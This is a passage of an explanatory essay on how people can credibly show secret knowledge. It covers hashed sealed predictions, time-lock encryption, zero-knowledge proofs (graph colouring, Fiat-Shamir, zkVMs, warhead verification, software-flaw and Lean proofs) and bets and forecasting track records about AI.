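Something similar happened in public during the 2014 football World Cup. A Twitter account claimed it could prove that FIFA, the sport's governing body, was corrupt, and appeared to have forecast that Germany would win the final 1–0 in extra time with a goal by Mario Götze. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) relayed an explanation of how to fake this by posting every plausible outcome on a locked account, deleting the wrong ones and then unlocking it. Someone had taken a screenshot of the account before the wrong guesses disappeared. StatsChat's *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (2014) noted that none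 of the forecasts was improbable by itself, and that Twitter let users delete posts and whole accounts.

Hashes make it easier to hide failed forecasts, because the author has no readable prediction to delete. Until the author reveals the text, readers can't tell a failed forecast from one whose date hasn't arrived. One commenter on Quirrell's post remarked that if the prediction was false he "need never say anything about it again." Another replied that he might well admit a mistake, since doing so would raise his standing on the forum. Nearly eight years later, he had not opened the hash. A commenter who had seen many hashed predictions, but never an opened one, said that a success would now be about as impressive as a winning lottery ticket surrounded by all the losing ones.

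### Ways to make authors open everything

The most direct remedy is a public register that numbers each sealed statement and keeps it permanently, as the Paris Academy does with its packets. Anthropic started a public ledger of hashes for undisclosed software flaws in April 2026. *Sealed Predictions*, by a pseudonymous AI worker called George, describes a website for predictions that publishes a salted hash and a public "premise" for each claim. Users cannot delete their claims, and the site automatically reveals each one on a date the user chose.

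George's site gives up some secrecy for this convenience. The server sees every claim in plain text and sends it to an OpenAI service that screens for offensive content. George could also decrypt the claims early, according to the post. That may be acceptable for a guess about an election, but someone at a rival of OpenAI could hardly use the site for a trade secret. A register that accepts only hashes avoids this problem, but it can't reveal the claims by itself.

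A register cannot show how many predictions an author has sealed elsewhere or under another name. Even one published hash may cover many statements. An author can combine a thousand of them with the tree method that Bayer and colleagues used for timestamps, publish only the final hash, and later reveal just one statement. Readers should therefore insist that each hash be computed directly from one complete text that includes its author's name. The name also prevents anyone who copies the hash from claiming the prediction.

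A participant in the 2022 discussion suggested publishing some information in plain text alongside the hash. For example, an author might say that this is the third of five sealed forecasts about mathematics tests, and that all five will open on 1 January 2028. Readers can then judge the whole set. If 2 of 20 forecasts with a 10% chance each come true, the author has done no better than luck. If 10 come true, luck is a poor explanation, since the chance of 10 or more is about 1 in 140,000. However, the plain text also reveals the subject to rivals, as the heading above Hooke's anagram did. Publishing only the number of forecasts reveals less, but it lets an author hide a failed forecast about AI among successful ones about other subjects, such as football.

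Authors can also promise to open all their commitments by a certain date. One of Quirrell's readers proposed asking him regularly and assuming he was wrong if he hadn't answered after a few months. Grossman's apple buyers reason the same way, and this reasoning works best when opening a commitment has no downside for the author. An author who was right may still stay silent because the idea is dangerous, or because they lost the salt needed to open the commitment.

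### Time-lock encryption

Time-lock encryption takes the decision away from the author. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed encrypting a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a computer has worked on it for a set time. The author chooses two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. To decrypt the message, a solver has to find

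a^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means starting with a number a, squaring it t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one. The author sets t to the desired delay in seconds multiplied by the number of squarings a computer can do in a second.

The author can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 11, q = 23, a = 2 and t = 10, then n is 253. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The author divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 220, which leaves 144, and calculates that 2¹⁴⁴ also leaves 71 after division by 253. The saving is trivial here, but with trillions of squarings the author needs less than a second and the solver needs years.

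In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. The essayist Gwern's survey *Time-lock encryption* records that two solutions arrived in 2019. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, had run an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. A research project called Cryptophage needed only two months on a specialised chip. Nobody had found a way to skip the squarings, but computers did each one much faster than Rivest had expected. The delay also starts only when somebody starts computing. A puzzle is therefore a poor way to seal a forecast that should open on a particular day.

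Rivest and colleagues also described a method that uses trusted agents and controls the release date more precisely. The author splits the key among several agents, and any large enough group of them can restore it on the agreed date. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023), in *tlock*, built a version on the League of Entropy, a network that then had 23 computers run by different companies, universities and foundations. Each computer holds a share of a secret, and every 30 seconds the computers jointly sign the number of the current round. An author encrypts a message to the number of a future round, and the signature on that number later serves as the key. Nobody running the network needs to know that the message exists. drand (2023), the project behind the network's software, announced on 28 March 2023 that the method worked on its main network.

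Once such a message is public, its author cannot stop it from opening. But if enough of the network's operators colluded, they could sign a future round early and read everything sealed to it, perhaps without anyone noticing. If too many operators left, the messages might never open. Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists work on the network through the last quarter of 2026, so the risk of closure seems small for a forecast about the next year or two, but it is harder to judge over decades. Cloudflare's *Future of drand* lists protection against quantum computers as something the project would still like to investigate.

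Time-lock encryption also needs a register. Without one, an author can publish a thousand encrypted forecasts on obscure websites and draw attention to only one. The others will all become readable, but nobody may think to look for them. Automatic opening can be a serious drawback when the knowledge is dangerous. A researcher who seals a weakness in an encryption method until 2028 cannot extend the delay if replacing that method takes longer than expected.

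### What an unopened hash is worth

In reply to Quirrell, one commenter posted forty zeros and said they were the SHA-1 hash of a prediction that somebody would break SHA-1. It was a joke, but forty zeros have the right form for a SHA-1 hash, and readers cannot tell from the string alone whether its author has any text that produces it. A bluffer can publish a hash as easily as someone with a real discovery can, so a hash by itself should hardly change a reader's beliefs. But if a well-known cryptographer publishes one without explanation, colleagues may suspect a new result and start looking for it.

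Revealing the hashed text shows what the author had written by the date the hash was published. If the text is a forecast, readers can then compare it with what happened. If it is only a claim that an unreleased model has proved a theorem, the hash shows only that the claim had been made by then. Readers can check the claim itself only if the author also hashed the proof or is now willing to publish it.

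## Zero-knowledge proofs, 1985 to 2024

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The writer of a sealed text can use one to show that it contains, say, a valid proof of a named theorem, without revealing the text. Cryptographers found in the 1980s that such proofs are possible for a very wide range of statements. By 2024, researchers had built them for flaws in well-known software and for computer-checked mathematics.

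### Proof by conversation

An ordinary proof usually gives away more than the fact it establishes. Someone who wants to show that 8,633 is not a prime number will normally point out that it equals 89 × 97, and the listener then knows the factors too. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, replaced the written proof with a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions. They had first presented the idea in 1985. In return for accepting a tiny chance of error, the verifier can become convinced without learning why the statement is true. Such a proof needs three properties:

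- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier almost certainly accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier could have produced everything they saw without the prover's help, given only that the statement is true.

One of the paper's examples shows why zero knowledge is hard to get right. A number is a square modulo x if it is the remainder when some square number is divided by x. Suppose a prover can recognise these squares but a verifier can't, and the prover wants to convince the verifier that y is not one. The verifier sends 20 numbers, each either a random square or a random square multiplied by y, and the prover has to say which each one is. The prover can always tell if y is not a square, but if y is a square, the two kinds look the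 same, so a lying prover would have to guess and would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts.

An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers because they already know them. But a dishonest verifier could send the number 42 and learn whether it is a square, which they may be unable to compute themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore required that the prover reveal nothing even to a verifier who breaks the rules.

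To show that a protocol meets this requirement, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that lacks the secret but produces records of the conversation that no efficient test can tell from real ones. If the verifier could have made such a record alone, they learn nothing useful from the conversation except that the statement is true. The simulation assumes this, so a zero-knowledge proof always reveals the claim itself. A company that used such a proof to show it had settled a famous conjecture would still reveal to its rivals whether the conjecture was true.

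### The colouring protocol

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives a protocol that works for a huge class of statements. The protocol uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. A three-colouring gives every point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Checking a colouring is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to find one for every large graph that has one.

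The prover has a colouring and wants to show this without revealing it. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that every red point might become blue, every blue point green and every green point red. The prover then seals each point's new colour in a separate commitment and sends them all to the verifier.
2. The verifier picks one edge at random.
3. The prover opens the two commitments at the ends of that edge.
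4. The verifier checks that they open correctly and show two different colours. If they do, the next round begins with a new shuffle and new commitments.

If the graph has no three-colouring, then whatever the prover seals, at least one edge must be wrong. With E edges, the verifier finds a wrong one with probability at least 1/E in each round, so a cheating prover survives k rounds with probability at most

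(1 − 1/E)ᵏ

For a graph with 100 edges, a cheating prover's chance of going undetected is 99% after one round, 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. It falls to one in a million after 1,375 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues used E² rounds for a graph with E edges, or 10,000 rounds here, which leaves a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The verifier sees only two different random colours in each round. The prover shuffles the colours before every round, so blue in one round is unrelated to blue in the next. Without the shuffle, the verifier could collect the colours of a few more points each round and eventually learn the whole colouring.

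The simulator for this protocol guesses which edge the verifier will pick. It seals two different random colours at the ends of that edge and zeros everywhere else. If the guess was right, it opens the two colours and keeps the round. Otherwise it discards the round and tries again. Each round takes about E attempts on average. The commitments hide the zeros, so the finished record looks like a genuine one even though the simulator never had a colouring.

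Anybody can fake a transcript of the protocol, so it convinces only the verifier who chose the edges. A company could use the protocol to persuade one regulator, but a journalist who later saw the transcript would have no reason to believe it.

The protocol gives evidence that the prover knows a colouring, as well as that one exists. If one could stop a successful prover just after it sends the commitments, ask about one edge, then return it to the same point and ask about another, enough repetitions would reveal the whole colouring. The prover must therefore have had the colouring or been able to work it out. A real verifier cannot rewind the prover, so the colouring stays secret.

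The protocol works for any statement whose evidence a computer can check quickly, because a computer can convert the statement into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when such evidence exists. Anyone who has the evidence can also convert it into a colouring. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, applied the idea to mathematics, so that a mathematician could give highly convincing evidence of knowing a proof without revealing anything about it. This would have suited Tartaglia when Cardano asked for his solutions.

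### Removing the conversation

Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *How To Prove Yourself*, found a way to do without the verifier's questions. In the colouring protocol, the prover would prepare the commitments for all the rounds at once, hash them together, and use the digits of the hash to choose the edges. The prover cannot pick convenient edges, because changing any commitment changes the hash and therefore the edges. The prover would then publish the commitments and openings as a single document, which anyone can check at any time.

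A forger can now fail in private and try again. With 1,375 rounds, a forger would need about a million attempts to get a set of questions they can answer, which a computer can easily make. Cutting the chance that an attempt succeeds to one in 2¹²⁸ takes about 8,800 rounds.

The method also assumes that a hash function's output is as unpredictable as a random choice. *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* (2025) discusses an attack by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov in which this assumption fails. They wrote a program that computes the hash function, and used it to make a seemingly secure proof system accept a false statement. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the situation "highly contrived" and did not expect practical attacks to follow. He is probably right about programs with an ordinary purpose, but a verifier should be more careful when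 the prover has written the program.

### Short proofs about any program

The colouring protocol is far too inefficient for most real uses. The graph for a serious computation could have millions of edges, and more edges require more rounds because a single bad one becomes easier to miss.

Cryptographers encode the computation so that one mistake shows up almost everywhere in the encoding. They usually use polynomials, expressions such as x³ + 2x + 5, though these may have millions of terms. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal at no more than d points. If a false step turns the correct polynomial into a different one of degree one million, and the verifier compares the two at a random point out of 2¹²⁸, the chance of missing the difference is at most about 3 × 10⁻³³.

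In 1992 Joe Kilian showed that a prover could commit to a long encoded proof with a tree of hashes, like the one Bayer and colleagues used for timestamps, and reveal only the few parts the verifier asks to see. Silvio Micali soon used Fiat and Shamir's method to remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. Proofs of this general kind became known as SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". "Argument" means that a prover with unlimited computing power could cheat. SNARKs became practical in the 2010s, largely because people wanted them for cryptocurrencies. Some of the shortest need a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

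Early users had to express each claim as a long list of equations. A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, lets users write an ordinary program instead. The software runs the program on a simulated processor and records each step as a row in a table, with the instruction, the processor's working values and anything the program reads from or writes to memory. A fixed set of equations checks that each row follows from the one before and that each read returns the value last written there. The zkVM then produces a short proof that some table satisfies the equations, starts from the agreed program and ends with the stated output. The hidden input appears only in the table, which the prover does not share.

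The verifier receives the output, the proof and a hash that identifies the program. They still need to read the program, because the proof shows only that it ran correctly. If a bug makes the program accept bad input, the prover can produce a valid proof of a false claim. Other researchers did this in 2026 with the program behind a proof that Google had published. Lean's *ArkLib* describes a project that is using computer-checked mathematics to look for errors in the proof systems themselves.

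People often call a system "ZK" even when it proves that a computation is correct but doesn't hide the input. A buyer who needs secrecy has to check that the system hides the input.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with physical objects. If a treaty required a country to dismantle warheads, inspectors would want to confirm that the warheads presented were real, but the country could not let them examine the design. Earlier proposals passed the measurements through an electronic device that would display only a pass or a fail. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that the inspector might use such a device to siphon off data, and the owner might rig it to pass a fake.

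Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), proposed a method that never records the sensitive data. It compares each object with a reference warhead that the inspector already believes to be genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and makes bubbles in detectors behind it. Where the object is denser, fewer neutrons get through and fewer bubbles form.

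Before the inspection, the country secretly loads each detector with as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent from forming. Suppose a detector would show 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way and 600 with a genuine warhead in the way. The country preloads 400, so the detector shows about 1,000 after the measurement. Every other detector also shows about 1,000, whatever the genuine warhead's design. A fake of a different shape or material makes some counts too high or too low.

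The country could try to pair a fake warhead with preloads made for it. To prevent this, the country has to prepare a set of detectors for each object, including the reference, and the inspector randomly assigns the sets to the objects. With one fake and one reference, the cheating goes undetected half the time. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

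Even the random variation in the counts must not reveal information. If exactly 400 bubbles were preloaded each time, only the other 600 would vary between measurements, and an inspector could estimate 600 from the amount of variation. The preload therefore has to vary randomly in the same way, so that the total has a typical spread of √1,000, or about 32, regardless of how many of the bubbles are preloaded.

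The 2014 results came from computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported a physical test of the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a cover. The researchers compared a reference arrangement with an identical one and four altered ones. The experiment supported the basic idea, although metal cubes viewed from one angle are much simpler than a warhead.

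Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often a cheat would succeed. Suppose a country presents nine fakes with one genuine reference, and the measurement misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The country escapes detection in a round if the one genuine preload is paired with the reference, a 1 in 10 chance, or if it isn't and the measurement misses the mismatch. The total probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and further rounds reduce it.

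The secrecy holds only if the country is honest and careful, because a mismatch leaves a partial image on the detectors. A country that cheats, or an honest one that puts a warhead in slightly the wrong place, risks revealing something about its objects. Glaser and Goldston suggested a commitment as a remedy. The inspector photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The country then checks the detectors in private, and if it releases them, the inspector compares them with the photographs to make sure nobody has altered them.

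The inspector also needs a genuine reference, perhaps a warhead taken from a deployed missile that the inspector chooses. The method cannot detect warheads that the country has hidden elsewhere, so confirming that a declaration is complete has to be done another way.

### Proving that software has a flaw

A security researcher who finds a serious flaw has to choose between publishing it, which helps attackers, and telling only the software's maker, who may ignore it or play it down. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for proving that such a flaw exists without showing how to trigger it. It translates a program into instructions for a simple simulated processor and adds checks for particular kinds of flaw. The researcher proves that some secret input makes the program run normally until one of those checks detects the flaw.

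"Cheesecloth: Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Real-World Vulnerabilities" (2023) describes zero-knowledge proofs of already public flaws in old versions of three programs. GRIT converts images for a games console, FFmpeg processes audio and video, and OpenSSL protects a large share of internet traffic. The OpenSSL flaw, called Heartbleed, let an outsider read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

| Program | What the flaw does | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
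|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Writes outside its allotted memory | 5,000 | 2 minutes 42 seconds | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg | Writes outside its allotted memory | 79,000 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 GB |
| OpenSSL | Leaks one user's data to another | 1.3 million | 23 hours 41 minutes | 203 GB |

Elsewhere the paper gives about 37 hours and 460 GB for OpenSSL. Either figure would be acceptable for a flaw as serious as Heartbleed, but too high for routine reports. The proofs were also interactive, so each would convince only the party that took part, such as the software's maker or a trusted coordinator.

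The proofs leak some information about the flaws. The FFmpeg proof reveals which program is at fault, that the flaw involves writing outside memory, and roughly how soon it occurs. A skilled attacker who learned that much about a new flaw would have a good idea where to look for it. The OpenSSL proof reveals a similar limit on the number of steps and some information about the types of instruction involved, but not which part of the software is responsible.

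Much of the work on OpenSSL went into defining a leak. Many security tools warn whenever an output appears to depend on secret data. They would flag a function that reads a password but always returns "true", even though it reveals nothing about the password. Programmers can tolerate such false warnings, but a proof must not report a leak where none exists. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore used a stricter test that misses some real leaks but never reports a false one. The verifier also has to inspect the annotations in the code that mark which data is private and which outputs are public.

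*Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) showed that zero-knowledge proofs of software exploitability could work without a program's source code, which outsiders often lack. Policy groups have since taken an interest in the idea. FDD's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a trial in which three modelled oil and gas companies used such proofs to report on 38 known flaws to an imaginary government partner.

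### Proving that one has a proof

Blum's idea became much easier to apply once mathematicians began writing proofs that computers can check. In Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, a theorem T is a precise formal statement and a proof p is a piece of code. A fairly small program, the type checker, decides whether p proves T. The claim "I have a proof of T" then becomes

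there is a p, known to the prover, for which typecheck(T, p) = true

*zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) describes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show a verifier that the prover has a valid proof of a statement T, without revealing that proof. The podcast Zero Knowledge calls it the first SNARK for proofs written in Lean.

zkPi handles only part of Lean, because its designers had to write the equations for the checker by hand. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a student report from MIT, point out that it omits quotient types, for example, which mathematicians use to treat different objects as the same. They avoided this restriction by running an existing Lean checker inside a zkVM. To prove in zero knowledge that they had a proof of n + m = m + n, their system needed 16 minutes and produced a file of about 4 KB, which takes about a quarter of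 a second to check. Lean itself checks the original proof in under three milliseconds.

The final step, which turns a large proof into a small zero-knowledge one, took most of the 16 minutes and takes about as long for a hard theorem as for an easy one. Without it, the system took two minutes, but the result did not hide the proof. Wang and colleagues found no obstacle to larger theorems except slowness. They also wrote their own checker for a small subset of Lean, which was faster on the simplest theorems but could not handle a proof that √2 is irrational.

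The zkVM system also publishes a hash of the hidden file and the number of definitions and theorems in it, which hints at the proof's length. The hash appears to be unsalted, so a rival who reconstructed the file exactly could confirm the match, though reconstructing a long proof exactly would be very hard.

The verifier has to make sure that the formal statement T means what the prover says. If the prover can hide a definition, "prime" in T may not mean prime. If the checker lets the prover add assumptions, the prover can assume the theorem. A careful verifier would write T independently, using standard definitions, and insist on a checker that allows only the usual axioms.

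### Which claims can have such a proof

A claim can be proved in zero knowledge only if somebody can write a program that checks whether the secret evidence is good enough to establish the public statement. Both sides also have to agree that the program tests the claim they care about. "I have a proof of theorem T" qualifies, and so does "I have an input that makes this version of FFmpeg write outside its memory."

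A zero-knowledge proof cannot establish that artificial general intelligence is three years away. The answer depends on things that have not happened yet, so no file that an insider could hold today would let a program confirm it. An insider could prove in zero knowledge that a sealed memo contains that forecast, but this would only show what the memo says.

A zero-knowledge proof cannot currently show that a model is safe, because nobody has written down what "safe" means in a form that a computer can check. Luick, Kolesar and colleagues note in *ZKSMT* that verifying an ordinary program's safety often comes down to showing that a logical formula has no solution, and their system proves this in zero knowledge. The formula might describe every way a program could write outside its memory. No comparable formula describes every way a model could help someone do harm, since that depends on what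 people ask, what they already know and what they do with the answers. A developer can prove something narrower, such as a hidden model's score on a fixed test, but the verifier then has to judge how well the test measures safety.

A valid zero-knowledge proof also does not show where the secret came from, unless its origin is part of the formal claim. A company could show that it had a Lean proof of an open conjecture, but not that its model had found the proof.

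## Bets, prediction markets and track records, 1988 to 2026

A forecaster who can't yet prove a forecast can bet money on it. Such a bet is a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a bluffer should expect to lose more than someone who knows the answer. Forecasters who answer many questions also build a record that strangers can check, even if they never explain their reasons.

### Idea futures

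Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that academic institutions tend to reward people for being popular rather than right. He proposed a market in which scientists would bet on disputed questions using contracts he called idea futures, which would give them a reason to be careful and honest. In *Idea Futures* (1996), he dates the idea to the autumn of 1988 and mentions several earlier publications that contained similar ideas.

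Suppose people disagree about whether an AI system will win a mathematics contest next year. A bank takes $1 and issues two contracts. One pays $1 if an AI wins and the other pays $1 if none does, so the bank owes $1 either way. People then trade the contracts. If the "yes" contract sells for 30 cents, that price is a public estimate that the chance is about 30%.

An engineer who knows that an unreleased model can already solve such problems would buy at 30 cents, which would push the price up. Onlookers would learn that somebody was confident, but not why. According to *Idea Futures Publications*, Hanson wrote in 1999 that information technology had greatly helped people find out what others have said, but had done much less to reveal what they know. The price can still reveal something valuable, since a rival who sees it jump to 80 cents may start work on the same problem.

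In a 1995 passage that appears in *quotes betting*, Hanson answered the objection that gamblers are often ignorant. He argued that most people who play commodity markets lose their stake and quit within a year, which leaves the market to the minority who have not gone broke. This is a good answer for a busy market, but it is less convincing for an obscure question about one company's next model, which may attract only a handful of traders.

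### What a bet reveals

A "yes" contract costs q and pays $1 if the event happens. A buyer who believes that the probability is p expects an average profit of

p − q

A risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about average profit, buys only if their probability p is greater than the price q. If they buy at 30 cents, they must believe the chance is above 30%, but they could believe it is 31% or 99%.

The size of the stake can narrow this down. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for making money grow over many bets, a bettor stakes this fraction of their wealth:

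(p − q) / (1 − q)

Someone who follows the rule and puts 60% of their savings into contracts priced at 50 cents must believe the chance is 80%, while someone who puts in 1% need only believe it is 50.5%. Outsiders seldom know how much a bettor owns, so they can rarely apply the rule precisely, but a small bet by a rich person is clearly weak evidence.

People also bet for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. An AI company that thinks a contract has a 40% chance of paying $1 might still spend $100,000 on it at 50 cents, because an expected loss of $20,000 is a small price for looking confident. Hedging can also mislead onlookers. An employee whose shares would fall if a rival released a better model might buy a contract as insurance that pays if that happens, even at a slightly unfavourable price.

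Prices on distant questions can also mislead because betting ties up money for years. If a contract on artificial general intelligence within ten years costs 5 cents, a sceptic who is certain that it won't happen must tie up 95 cents for a decade to earn 5. Few people would bother, so the price could stay at 5 cents even if every well-informed person thought the chance was nil. A trader who commented on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a LessWrong post about AI and mathematics, similarly complained that he had found a price that looked like a bargain, but buying would mostly lock up his money.

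### Why a known insider finds no partner

A bet also needs someone to take the other side. Milgrom and the economist Nancy Stokey proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) that private information alone gives rational people no reason to trade. They assumed the traders begin with the same beliefs and have already made every trade they want for other reasons. If one trader then learns something and offers a bet, the others should ask why and refuse.

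Suppose a contract is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing. An insider who knows the outcome buys only if it will pay, while ordinary traders buy or sell at random. If one trader in ten is an insider, an offer to buy raises the chance of payment to 55%, so a careful seller will ask for at least 55 cents. If half the traders are insiders, the seller will ask for 75 cents. If the buyer is certainly an insider, the seller will ask for $1, which leaves the buyer no profit.

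A researcher at an AI company who publicly offers to bet on the company's next model may therefore find no takers. The offer could still persuade people, but only if a bluffer would be afraid to make it. Once everyone refuses to bet with AI researchers, a bluffer can safely offer any amount, so the offer is no longer evidence that the researcher knows something others don't.

In real markets, some people trade for fun, to hedge, or because they overrate their own judgment. An insider can profit from them by staying anonymous. But the public then sees the price move without learning that an insider moved it, so the trade gives the insider no credibility.

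A sponsor who wants the information can also pay for it. Hanson later designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated trader that always quotes a price and can't lose more than an amount its sponsor sets in advance. A government agency could use it to buy forecasts from insiders whom nobody else would bet against, if the insiders' employers allowed it.

### How many forecasts it takes

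Instead of finding people to bet with, a forecaster can publish probabilities for readers to compare with the public's. Suppose an insider gives an 80% chance to each of a series of events, and the public gives 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds that the insider's probabilities are right rather than the public's by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

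Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. On average, each question adds

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

to the logarithm of the odds. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A likelihood ratio of 20, like that of the test in the first section's example, needs ln 20, or about 3.00 nats. The insider therefore needs about 3.00/0.193, or 16, independent questions.

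Luck matters in a series this short. If 13 of the 16 events happen, the ratio is about 29, but if 12 happen it is about 7. The insider has a 60% chance of reaching a ratio of 20 with 16 questions and a 91% chance with 36. If the public's 50% was right, someone who knew nothing and said 80% every time would reach 20 after 16 questions about 1% of the time.

The number of questions depends heavily on how far the insider disagrees with the public:

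| Insider's probability | Public's probability | Average nats per question | Questions for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.005 | 599 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | 149 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.193 | 16 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.495 | 7 |
| 50% | 2% | 1.273 | 3 |

If an insider has only one big secret, it may help with only one question. Questions about AI are also seldom independent, because one successful training run can settle ten of them at once. And the calculation holds only if readers see every forecast, which is not guaranteed when forecasts are sealed.

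### Forecasters who pass tests without knowing anything

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone doesn't prove knowledge, because an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated too. In a town where it rains on half of all days, somebody who says "50%" every day is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody anything new.

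This trick requires knowing how often it rains. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the climate can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster looks only at their own record. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 40% and too seldom after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster then chooses between 40% and 50% at random. If it rains, a forecast of 40% makes the record worse and a forecast of 50% makes it better, while a dry day has the opposite effect. With suitable odds, the harm and the benefit roughly cancel. The choice has to be random because an opponent who controlled the weather and could predict the forecast could ruin the forecaster's calibration by making it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

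Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, extended this result from calibration to any test that examines only forecasts and outcomes over a fixed period and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In a game where an opponent chooses the outcomes and the forecaster tries to pass the test, a forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy would know the true probabilities, and so would almost always pass. The minimax theorem of game theory then guarantees a randomised way of forecasting that almost always passes against every strategy, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which one the opponent is using.

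Sandroni proved that such a strategy exists, but not that anyone could carry it out. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) described a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are too hard for any practical computer.

Babaioff, Blumrosen, Lambert and Reingold (2011) gave a different reply in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*. A buyer of forecasts, they argued, needs to reward only those experts whose knowledge would be useful to her. She can therefore offer a contract that compares the expert's forecast with her own belief. Suppose she thinks an event has a 50% chance and the expert reports r. A simple contract of this kind pays the expert

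$1,000 × ln(r / 0.5) − $100

if the event happens, and the same with 1 − r in place of r if it doesn't. A negative result means that the expert pays her. An expert who knows that the chance is 80% earns $93 on average by saying so. Someone who knows no more than the buyer loses $100 by reporting 50%, and about $323 on average by pretending to know that it is 80%. Only the informed expert should accept.

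The contract excludes an expert who knows that the true chance is 50%, since they cannot improve on the buyer's estimate. Sandroni's result covers only tests that pass every informed forecaster, so it does not apply. The contract works only if a bluffer can pay. A company close to bankruptcy might accept it and hope to get lucky.

Comparing a track record with the public's forecasts protects against bluffers in much the same way. If the public's probabilities are correct, no strategy gives an uninformed forecaster more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20.

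But the public has often been wrong about AI. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces median forecasts of when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. In July 2021 the median date was 2043. A year later it was 2029, and an AI won gold in 2025. Someone who always predicted an earlier date than the median would have built an excellent record with no inside knowledge. A good record against the public therefore shows that a forecaster knew something useful, but possibly only the direction of the public's error.

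### Betting on the end of the world

Pessimists about AI cannot collect on an ordinary bet that humans will go extinct. The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks such fears are fanciful, got round this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, $100 in advance (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

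The bet looks like a statement that Yudkowsky thought doom more likely than not, but it was also a loan. If r is the yearly interest rate above inflation at which he could otherwise borrow for 13 years, the bet was profitable for him if his probability of doom was greater than

1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

The threshold is 50% at an interest rate of zero, about 35% at 2%, and zero at 5.5%. Caplan wrote that for him it was mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

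Yudkowsky's motives make the bet even harder to interpret. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, and Caplan had never lost a bet, so Yudkowsky joked that he was exploiting Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. Readers of Caplan's blog pointed out that the sum was trivial, and that Caplan was also betting that Yudkowsky would remember to pay and be able to.

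In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on similar terms, with the AI pessimist Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists at the start of 2030. The shorter period makes this bet more revealing. At a real interest rate of 2%, Colbourn should accept only if he puts the chance of doom above about 46%. The bet would make sense purely as a loan only if he faced an interest rate of about 19%.

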